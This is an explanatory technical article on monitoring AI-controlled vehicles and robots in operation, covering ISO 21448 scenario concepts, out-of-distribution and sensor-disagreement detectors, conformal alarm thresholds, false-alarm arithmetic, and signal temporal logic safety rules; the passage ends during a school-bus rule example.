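# Monitoring AI-controlled physical systems in operation and finding new failure scenarios from field data

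## Why AI-controlled machines need monitoring after release

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment. In an automated car, for example, cameras and radar feed a computer that steers and brakes. Drones, surgical robots and insulin pumps are also cyber-physical systems. Many of these machines now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer, such as the software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. Monitoring in operation means watching these machines after release, as customers use them in weather and traffic that no test engineer arranged, and using the records to find and remove dangers that the developer did not know about.

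*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking (AEB) as its running example. The AEB system uses machine learning to sense its surroundings, assesses the situation, and overrides the driver when a crash is close. It cannot wait for a human to confirm, because a person could not react in time. A correct intervention prevents an accident, but braking hard when the road ahead is clear can cause a rear-end collision.

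Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from the standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer means the system to work, such as roads, speeds and weather. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road, is designed to work only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). A scenario is a sequence of events and conditions that the system must handle, such as a car overtaking on the left, cutting in ahead and then slowing down. A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that sets off unsafe behaviour. In an example from ISO (2022), an AEB system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever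 made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend.

### Unsafe with nothing broken

In the road-sign case, the camera, computer and brakes all work as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, instead covers failed parts and software bugs. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues use potholes to show what this approach can miss. If the system's definition doesn't say that the car must slow down for bad road surfaces, an ISO 26262 analysis will never produce a safety requirement about them.

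ISO 21448 covers what it calls functional insufficiencies. These include gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, and technical limits, such as a sensor's range. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it, and even then harm usually requires other conditions. The standard gives the example of a highway assistant that steers while the driver is supposed to watch the road. For someone to get hurt, one condition must send the car onto a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive, and another condition must stop the driver-monitoring camera from detecting the inattention. Many activations should therefore end without harm, so a fleet can provide warnings well before a crash if someone keeps records.

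The line between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them apart because the remedies differ. Werling and colleagues, whose framework BMW used to release its system, find the separation burdensome because a manufacturer has to keep two sets of terms and documents consistent. They also object to expecting engineers to resolve every error they identify, a habit inherited from ISO 26262. A perception system that must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre will sometimes fail, however much work goes into it.

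The difference matters for monitoring, however the standards define it. A dead sensor can produce a fault code, but a misread sign may not, because the software computed its answer normally and nothing inside the car marks that answer as wrong.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer has identified them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The AEB system would fill the four classes roughly like this:

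| | System behaves safely | System behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer has identified the scenario** | The car ahead brakes in clear daylight, and the AEB system responds in time | The AEB system brakes for a certain kind of sign, and the developer has found this out |
| **Developer has not identified the scenario** | An odd combination of traffic and weather that the system would handle anyway | A situation that nobody has thought to test, in which the system would brake for nothing or fail to brake |

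The lower right-hand cell of the diagram holds the unknown unsafe scenarios, which are the main reason for monitoring. Developers can assess the known unsafe scenarios directly and change the function until the risk is acceptable. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to argue from statistical testing that the remaining risk from the unknown ones is low enough. The paper also cautions that the size of a cell represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk. One common scenario that causes deaths can carry more risk than thousands of rare ones that cause minor damage. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for the number or probability of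 hazardous scenarios.

A scenario's place in the table also applies only to one version of the system at one time. Discovering the scenario moves it up a row, and a successful correction moves it left. A careless software update can move it back.

The 2019 predecessor of the standard had no clause on operation. ISO added one, Clause 13, in 2022. It requires the manufacturer to define a field monitoring process before release and to run it while customers use the vehicle. Reichenbächer and colleagues list what can reopen the risk evaluation: a previously unidentified hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition, or a change in an assumption, such as new traffic rules. Vehicles with higher levels of automation may also need an on-board recorder, which could keep the scenarios in which the system made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver unexpectedly took over, or the car brought itself to a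 minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) mention in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that field data can also be used to check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

All this applies only to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Drones and insulin pumps also have unknown unsafe scenarios, but their makers' obligation to monitor for them has to come from another source.

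### Why testing before release leaves scenarios out

Engineers can test only a sample of scenarios because there are too many to list. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number that a system may meet in its lifetime virtually infinite, even before counting variations in weather, lighting and country. If a scenario is described by just ten features, such as road type, rain and the behaviour of the nearest car, and each feature has five possible values, there are 9,765,625 combinations. An eleventh such feature multiplies the total by five.

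Engineers don't need to test every combination of conditions, because many never occur, many are harmless, and a well-chosen sample can represent a large family of similar cases. The difficulty is knowing in advance which combinations are dangerous. Werling and colleagues hold that engineers can improve a pedestrian detector but can never be certain that it will meet its requirement under a new combination of environmental factors. Test driving doesn't resolve this uncertainty either, because showing statistically that rare failures are rare enough requires driving impractical distances.

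The machine's environment also changes. Rueß and Burton describe an "open context" as an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions, and they point out that it can shift after the design is finished. Assumptions that hold in one place can also fail in another. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from a German research and industry cluster, gives the example of a roundabout function that relies on other drivers keeping to their lanes. A developer who restricted the function to countries where drivers generally do so would still have to disable it in a city like Rome.

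Learned components add another difficulty because nobody can fully specify what they should do. Engineers can set a maximum error rate for an object detector, but they have no rule that determines, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian. They use training examples in place of that rule. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) repeats a slogan for this practice, "data is the new specification". Anything the examples omit is left unspecified. SafeTRANS gives the hypothetical example of a database that labels people in the road as pedestrians without separating adults from children. A driver assistance system built on it might predict that every pedestrian will look before stepping out, and so fail to anticipate a child who runs after a ball without looking.

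Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that shows why test results can go stale. They define the error G of a trained network N as

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here x ranges over all possible inputs, and f(x) is the correct answer. The bracketed term is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. As an invented example, suppose a detector errs on one image in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If fog makes up 1% of driving, the overall error rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where fog makes up 10% of driving, the error rate rises more than fivefold, to about 11 in 10,000, even though the software has not changed.

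### The working loop

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on what it finds. The process has six steps, shown here for an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that brakes for a sign.

| Step | What happens | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The car brakes hard with nothing ahead, and the driver overrides it | An alarm with a time and the condition that set it off |
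| Record | The car saves the seconds before and after the alarm | Images, the list of detected objects, speed, position, software version |
| Identify the scenario | Engineers find the same pattern in other records and describe it | A scenario description with a range for each parameter |
| Explain the cause | Engineers vary the parameters until the false braking comes and goes | The triggering condition and the insufficiency it activates |
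| Correct | The developer retrains the detector or restricts the function | A changed version of the system |
| Check the correction | Engineers run the new version through the new scenario and the old ones | Evidence for the safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe), and conditions to watch for in the fleet |

Every hand-over can lose information that a later step needs. If the recording leaves out the list of detected objects, engineers can see that the car braked but not that the software had classified a sign as a vehicle, so they have to start by guessing at the cause. ASAM, the association behind the OpenSCENARIO language for describing traffic scenarios, describes similar hand-overs in *Workflows for safety engineers* for a hazardous scenario found in simulation. The engineer logs the incident, analyses it and runs a sensitivity analysis to find which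 parameters matter. If the existing pool of scenarios cannot reproduce the incident in all its imagined variants, the engineer adds new scenarios, and then exports the triggering condition with its context.

The steps run at very different speeds. A runtime monitor on the machine has milliseconds to seconds to raise an alarm and start a fallback, such as a controlled stop, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. The fallback can protect the car that is in trouble, but it leaves the cause in place, and the next car will meet the same sign with the same software. The developer can remove the cause, but this takes days to months because people have to collect the recordings, reproduce the failure, change the software, test it and distribute it.

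Bensalem and colleagues connect the two loops through the monitors. By combining information from several monitors, the system can ignore a misclassification that doesn't affect the control decision, or take a protective measure, such as switching from an advanced controller to a basic one. The same information can also go back to the developer as a new scenario for the training data.

The weak point of monitoring is detecting failures. A monitor raises an alarm only for conditions that its designers anticipated or that it has learned to treat as abnormal, so it may not raise one when a detector misses a pedestrian. The evidence then has to come from outside the software, such as from a driver taking the wheel, a complaint or a collision. Driver takeovers provide plenty of evidence while a person is watching the road. At Level 4 and above, the system itself must provide the fallback, so there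 are far fewer takeovers to learn from when the system has the most responsibility.

### Where the idea came from

Carmakers have built self-checks called on-board diagnostics into vehicles for decades. *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, counts them as an early form of runtime monitoring and says the second generation, OBD-II, became mandatory in the United States in 1996. In this classical form, an engineer programs both the fault condition and the response, which works much better for broken parts than for misread road signs.

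Industry-wide learning from incidents is older in aviation than in automated driving. A SafeTRANS roadmap, first submitted to the German research ministry in December 2021, describes international rules for automated driving that were still being negotiated when it was written. Under these rules, manufacturers and national authorities would exchange information about incidents and accidents, which SafeTRANS compares to a process that the US Federal Aviation Administration has supervised for many years. The roadmap also calls for "cyclic learning", in which machines collect data in use and developers use it for further training.

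Bensalem and colleagues combined these ideas in 2023, drawing on the European research project FOCETA. They call for a continuous loop in which runtime monitors link development and operation, and engineers can trace requirements through each design change. They propose a way to engineer such systems but report no results from a working fleet.

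## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and perception errors during operation

Nothing inside a car marks a misread road sign as wrong, so a runtime monitor has to rely on indirect evidence. It computes a score from each input, such as a camera image, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Designs differ mostly in how they compute the score. For a given scoring method, the threshold determines how many failures the monitor misses and how often it interrupts a working system.

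A monitor can measure a network's input, its output or its internal representation of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) takes this division from the guidance of EASA, the European aviation regulator. For all three, engineers usually have to build the monitor without examples of the failures it should catch, because they would have used any they had to train a better network. They therefore collect data from normal operation and treat departures from it as suspicious. An input unlike a learned component's training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

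### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. If engineers train it on images from ordinary driving, it rebuilds those well, and it usually does worse on something different, such as heavy rain at night. The score is the average squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x′:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x[c, i, j] − x′[c, i, j])²

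W and H are the width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels (usually three), and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel. The calculation uses only the image, so it works alongside any driving network, including one whose internals can't be accessed.

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) used this score to build an early driving monitor, SelfOracle. They computed the score for images from normal driving and fitted a Gamma distribution to the results, a natural choice for a sum of squared errors if the individual pixel errors are roughly normal. They used the fitted curve to set a threshold that only a chosen fraction of normal scores, such as one in 1,000, should exceed. SelfOracle also tracks the score's trend from frame to frame so that it can raise an alarm before the car gets into trouble.

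The researchers tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator, on networks trained to steer by copying a human driver. They added rain, snow and a day-night cycle, none of which were in the training data, and looked for collisions and cars leaving the road. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of these events, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. It outperformed DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking inputs, by a factor of almost three.

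Six seconds is long enough to begin a controlled stop, but it was the longest warning, not a typical one. The experiment also suited the method because the test conditions were both new to the network and hard to drive in, so unfamiliar inputs and failures tended to occur together. If the network misread an ordinary-looking street, there would be no such warning, because the autoencoder would still reconstruct the image well.

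### Distance in the network's features

Pixels are a crude basis for comparison. A new billboard changes thousands of them without making the road any harder to drive. Engineers can instead compare features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes on the way to its answer. They record the feature vector φ(x) of every training image, calculate the mean vector μₖ for each class k (cars, pedestrians and so on), and estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features normally vary together. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

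M(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 scores 9. The matrix Σ⁻¹ does the same scaling for many features at once, so a small change in a normally steady feature can raise the score more than a large change in one that varies widely.

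In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the object list, the table of surrounding road users that a car uses to plan its movements. They describe each object by its position, speed and orientation over time. They then hide four time steps and train an encoder so that a small second network can predict the encoder's representation of the hidden steps from the remaining steps. This training method, called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), needs no labelled anomalies. A standard outlier method then measures how far a new object's representation is from those of the training objects.

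They tested the monitor on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 real traffic scenes lasting 20 seconds each. They knew of no public data set with labelled anomalies in object lists, so they made their own by adding about 5 m/s to an object's speed at one time step. A randomly chosen corrupted object received a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one in 88% of cases, compared with 59% when the same outlier method was applied to the raw speeds and positions. The monitor caught 23.4% of the corrupted objects at a 1% false-alarm rate and 52.9% at a 5% rate. To catch 95% of them, it had to flag 52.8% of the normal objects as well.

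Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor remains useful under a strict limit on false alarms. That is reasonable for their purpose of flagging objects for later analysis without intervening in the driving, but a monitor that misses three quarters of the errors would be a poor trigger for emergency braking. The artificial errors are also simple. A car that seems to gain 18 km/h for half a second is a tracking glitch, so little can be inferred from the results about how the monitor would respond to a traffic situation that nobody had imagined.

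### Disagreement between networks and between sensors

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, for example from different random starting values. All M networks process the same image. If the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the score can be the variance of their answers around the mean answer f̄(x):

V(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.4. If they instead propose 2, −8, 12, 5 and −1 degrees, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 43.6. The networks tend to disagree more where they had little training data. Reading the confidence of one network would take much less computing, but Stocco and colleagues rejected that option because such confidence values are known to be unreliable in complex driving networks.

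The weakness of an ensemble is that its members usually learn from the same data. If the training set contained no children running after balls, all five networks may predict that the child will stop at the kerb. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, include among their design principles for industry that a monitor should not share a dangerous failure mode with the component it watches. Comparing different kinds of sensor comes closer to this. For two perception systems that report the same object, the comparison can be written as

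D = maxₖ |aₖ − bₖ| / τₖ

where aₖ and bₖ are the two values for attribute k, such as distance or width, and τₖ is the difference that engineers tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm if D exceeds 1, if the two systems assign different classes, or if only one of them reports the object.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in a Volkswagen ID.3 that makes this type of comparison between two learned models, one using camera images and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar usually detects objects farther away than a camera does, so comparing every object would produce many harmless mismatches. The monitor compares only objects inside a "Safe Zone" that it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. The tolerances come from the hazard analysis.

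In a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, the researchers placed a box in the car's path and put a poster of another car on the box. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle. Once the poster entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. A separate anomaly monitor, which detects camera images unlike the training data, flagged a person lying in the road. The training data contained pedestrians, but none lying down. After the team retrained the perception model with the recording, the same scene no longer raised an alarm.

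This qualitative demonstration used two staged scenes and yielded no detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers had not yet validated the architecture's intended fallback, an automatic switch to a simpler perception method. Their design relies on a majority vote, but the car had only two models, so a disagreement meant that at least one was wrong without identifying which. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, since dense fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time.

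A car can also compare a sensor's detections at different moments. *Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026) gives the example of a camera system that detects an object at 10 metres but did not consistently detect it at 20 metres, although it should have in clear weather. The later detection shows what the system should have detected in the earlier images. This may come too late to help in that encounter, but over many encounters these comparisons give a detection rate without anyone labelling the images.

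Borth and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities that links rain, lens scratches, image contrast and detection, to work out why the detection rate has fallen. Seasons make the cause harder to identify, because good weather can raise the rate while scratches on the lens are lowering it. There is also nothing to compare when the camera never detects an object at any distance.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

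SelfOracle's threshold depends on the Gamma curve fitting the scores. Conformal prediction avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Engineers collect n runs in which the system worked properly and note the highest score in each. They sort these n values and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ. The threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, k is 95. Now suppose that the system makes one more successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It can exceed the threshold only by landing in the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

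The argument holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under unchanging conditions satisfy this. The number of calibration runs also limits how low δ can go. A bound of 1% requires at least 99 runs, and a bound of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. The bound covers only false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that a similar result for missed failures would require failure data, which the method is meant to work without.

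Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when a robot's gripper touches an object. A constant threshold must be above the highest normal peak, which makes it too lenient when normal scores are low. Functional conformal prediction replaces it with a band over time, made of the average score at each moment plus a calibrated margin. *FailureSpot* (2026) builds such a band from successful robot runs held out from training. Taking a separate quantile at every time step loses the guarantee for the whole run, because each step adds another chance for a normal run to cross the threshold. The band works less well when runs vary greatly in length, since the same time step can then fall at different stages of the task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps a constant threshold for this reason.

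Exchangeability fails when conditions shift. Suppose engineers calibrate a car's monitor in a dry summer and the car then drives through winter. If snow raises the scores of safe runs, a winter run's highest score is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, and a monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% might raise alarms on 30% of safe runs. Engineers may welcome the extra alarms, but they can no longer predict how many there will be. A shift can also lower the scores and cause the monitor to miss failures. Recalibrating with winter runs restores the bound for winter, provided that someone has noticed the change and confirmed which runs were successful.

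### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Much of the recent work on conformal thresholds concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output a robot arm's movements. Laboratory robots can repeat a task many times, so researchers can collect both calibration runs and real failures.

SAFE, from 2025, attaches a small network called a probe to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its actions, without changing the policy. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on the method, the probe outputs a risk score at each step, and functional conformal prediction sets the threshold over time. *SAFECAST* examines how well the detector works when the images, the instructions or both differ from those in the source data, and tries to make it more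 robust by changing the data used to train the probe and calibrate the threshold. FAIL-Detect, also from 2025, learns only from successful behaviour because failure data is scarce.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares thresholds on OpenVLA, a policy that succeeded in 51% of its runs. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes passed. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 0.859 on tasks the detector had seen and 0.792 on new ones, while a constant conformal threshold scored 0.850 and 0.833. So calibration did not help on familiar tasks and seemed to help on unfamiliar ones, although the gap of 0.04 is not much larger than the variation between random seeds, about 0.03. With another policy, π₀, both thresholds did noticeably worse, and a time-varying conformal threshold was more stable.

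Detectors often combine two scores, and the rule for combining them affects both false alarms and missed failures. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* raises an alarm only if the observation looks unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also uncertain. This reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if either of its two scores crosses its threshold, which catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. If each score has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%.

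An alarm is easier to act on if it includes the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp, but results for classifying failures are weaker. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a probe on a real robot classified 54% to 57% of failures correctly on tasks it had seen, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data. On new tasks, its accuracy was 13% to 22%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

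Small experiments also provide limited evidence about rare events. *VLA-FAIL* evaluates each policy on six real-world tasks with roughly 80 runs. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would on average produce fewer than one false alarm in 80 successful runs, so a test of that size could hardly distinguish it from a detector with a 0.1% rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, lists interventions triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of the field.

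### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Many of these detectors measure unfamiliarity, while a safety engineer wants to know about errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the two are different enough for good results on unfamiliarity to give a false impression of safety. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

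D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor would raise an alarm on exactly the inputs outside this set. The set is specific to one network, so retraining changes it, whereas an image's resemblance to the training data does not depend on which network processes it.

In one experiment, a network correctly classified 93.7% of the original test images in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images of animals and vehicles. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when the brightness was doubled and to 37.9% when it was quadrupled. It isn't obvious how bright an image must be to count as out-of-distribution, but suppose we draw the line at double brightness and build a perfect detector of brightened images. Given 1,000 original and 1,000 double-brightness images, it rejects all of the brightened ones. This removes 196 errors but also discards 804 correct answers, and the 63 errors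 among the originals go undetected. The detector therefore catches about three quarters of the network's errors, but about four out of five of its alarms reject correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new classes, changed conditions and deliberate attacks. They found that the monitor that is best at detecting unfamiliar images is not necessarily the best at detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even training images can be misclassified, so a monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data will accept some errors even when it works as intended. Guérin and colleagues improved the monitors by fitting them only to training images that the network had classified correctly.

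In driving, too, the same image noise can matter more in some scenarios than in others. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a VLA model that plans a car's path, and looked for the strongest noise at which its average path error stayed within 15% of its error on clean images. In four of the six well-sampled scenario types, including stop signals and intersections, the model stayed within this limit even at the highest noise level tested. Traffic lights and crossing vehicles are high-contrast and remain visible through heavy noise. The model reached the limit at lower noise levels when keeping its lane or following another vehicle. A detector of noisy images would treat all these scenarios alike. The result is somewhat uncertain, since only 56% to 58% of the statistical resamples supported the higher noise tolerance for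 stop signals and intersections, and path error does not directly measure collisions.

In work on camera-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) counts an input as within scope if the network is acceptably accurate on it. This suits a landing system because its estimate of the runway's position will never be exactly right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* instead proposes monitoring the network's internal features. The monitor would discard a position estimate if the features it normally relies on were missing. It could therefore raise an alarm even when the image looks normal and the network's output is confident.

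Defenders of OOD detection can reply that it has uses beyond catching errors on the spot. Fertig and colleagues want flagged objects to go back to the manufacturer, who can build data sets of difficult cases from them. An unfamiliar scene that the car handled correctly is a nuisance if it causes an emergency stop, but it is useful evidence about an untested situation for a developer choosing what to store and label. Errors on familiar inputs still need a different kind of signal, such as disagreement between sensors or a driver taking over.

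### Measuring whether a monitor makes the system safer

A wrong output seldom causes an accident by itself. Kaakai and Raffi worry more about errors that persist, because the longer an error lasts, the more likely it is to coincide with another failure. A monitor may therefore catch many harmless errors and miss the few that could contribute to an accident.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring the effect on the whole system. For any input, let S be the safety score that the machine accumulates over the rest of its run, and P its score for progress on its task. The three measures are averages over all the inputs that the machine may meet in its operational design domain, weighted by how likely each one is:

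Safety gain = average of [S with the monitor − S without it]

Residual hazard = average of [S with perfect perception − S with the monitor]

Availability cost = average of [P without the monitor − P with it]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. Engineers can't compute these averages over every possible situation, so they estimate them from a test set and have to choose how to calculate S and P. Guerin and colleagues show how much the results depend on that choice by scoring the same monitors in two ways.

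| Test | What S measures | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car and pedestrian | Collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe landing zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not applicable |
| Drone landing | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not applicable |

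In the car test, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in a simulator. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside when they measured detection errors, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80% when they measured collisions.

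False alarms were so disruptive partly because a single alarm ended the drive, and each simulation lasted 220 frames. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each frame, it would stop 89% of the runs. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without its unit, which could be a frame, an object, a clip or a whole journey.

In the drone test, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing zone from a camera image, and the monitor checked the candidates. If the monitor rejected a good zone and there was no other safe one, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor therefore made the outcome worse on some images, which a score that counts only the unsafe zones rejected would not show.

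### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that one clip in 10,000 contains a failure, and that a monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other clips. A million clips contain 100 failures, of which the monitor detects 95. The remaining 999,900 clips produce 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,094 alarms is real.

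Improving the detection rate to 100% would add only five true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 95 true alarms among 1,095. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be true. At the same one-in-10,000 frequency, the JEPA monitor, with a 23.4% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce about 23 true alarms in every 10,000. Its test results didn't show this low share because half of the objects in the test set were corrupted.

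Kaakai and Raffi describe a monitor for weld inspection at Renault. LNE, an independent French testing body, evaluated it on 11,000 images. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the badly blurred, dark or overexposed images, and between 68% and 79% of its alarms were correct. If bad images are rarer in the factory than in the test set, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct there. The evaluation also did not count wrong verdicts on welds.

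The 95% detection rate is harder to establish than the 1% false alarm rate. Engineers can count false alarms on recordings of normal operation, but they have no representative sample of the situations they failed to foresee. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that engineers can compare advanced detectors of out-of-scope use on data sets but cannot state their absolute detection rates. They can calculate a rate for some simpler checks. For example, if half of all out-of-scope use is driving outside Germany, and the car recognises 99% of those cases from its location, this check alone detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use.

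How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm triggered an emergency stop, nearly 10,000 false alarms per million clips would make a car unusable. But the same monitor can help a developer find failures to study, because it narrows a million clips to about 10,000, in which failures are 94 times more common than in the full set.

Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms much further. If each has the rates in the example and their errors are independent, both will raise an alarm on about 90 of the 100 failures and about 100 of the normal clips. But two monitors that watch the same camera are unlikely to make independent errors. If low sun sets off both, requiring them to agree removes hardly any of those false alarms.

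## Checking behaviour against safety rules and switching to a fallback

Perception detectors look for problems in what the machine senses. A runtime monitor can also check what the machine does, such as how close it gets to the vehicle ahead or whether it moves when it should stand still. Engineers write safety rules for this behaviour as formulas that can refer to time, and the monitor evaluates them repeatedly during operation. If the machine is about to break a rule, a simpler controller can take over. This method needs no examples of past failures, but someone must think of each rule in advance, and the monitor needs correct information to apply it.

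### Writing a rule as a formula

Engineers often write safety rules in signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula combines comparisons such as "distance greater than 5 m" with the logical operators "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as "always during the next 10 seconds", "eventually within 5 seconds" and "until".

A formula is either true or false of a given drive, but STL also assigns it a number, the robustness ρ. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, describe it as a measure of how firmly the system satisfies or violates the rule. For the rule "always stay more than 5 m away", with d(t) as the distance at time t,

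ρ = minₜ (d(t) − 5)

If the car measures distances of 12, 8 and 5.5 m, these exceed the 5 m minimum by 7, 3 and 0.5 m. The smallest margin is ρ, so the car kept the rule with 0.5 m to spare. A fourth reading of 4.2 m would change ρ to −0.8, and the negative sign means the car broke the rule. "Always" and "and" take the minimum of their parts, "eventually" and "or" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign.

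These operations can mix units. For a rule that limits both distance and speed, they take the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second, so engineers have to scale the numbers before the result means much.

A monitor can also act before ρ reaches zero. *REDriver* (2024) describes a tool that corrects the planned path of Apollo, an open-source driving system, when the robustness of a traffic law falls below a threshold. The researchers ran Apollo 100 times with the tool and 100 times without it in each of three junction scenarios, chosen because Apollo tended to break the law there. Apollo obeyed the law more often with the tool, but the gain was small at a T-junction with heavy traffic. Raising the threshold to 1 or more made overreactions more likely, because many lawful paths had a robustness of exactly 1.

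### A rule checked against the wrong facts

Now take the rule "remain stopped while a school bus shows its signals". Let s(t) be +1 if the car's list of detected objects contains a school bus with its signals on, and −1 otherwise. Let v(t) be the car's speed in metres per second, and count anything up to 0.1 m/s as stopped. At every moment, either there is no signalling bus or the car is stopped:

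ρ = minₜ max(−s(t), 0.1 − v(t))

If the car waits behind a detected bus, ρ is 0.1. If it pulls away at 5 m/s, ρ falls to −1 and the monitor raises an alarm. But if the perception software mistakes the bus for an ordinary truck, s is −1 and ρ is at least 1 at any speed. The monitor then raises no alarm, and its margin is at least ten times as large as for a car that waits correctly.

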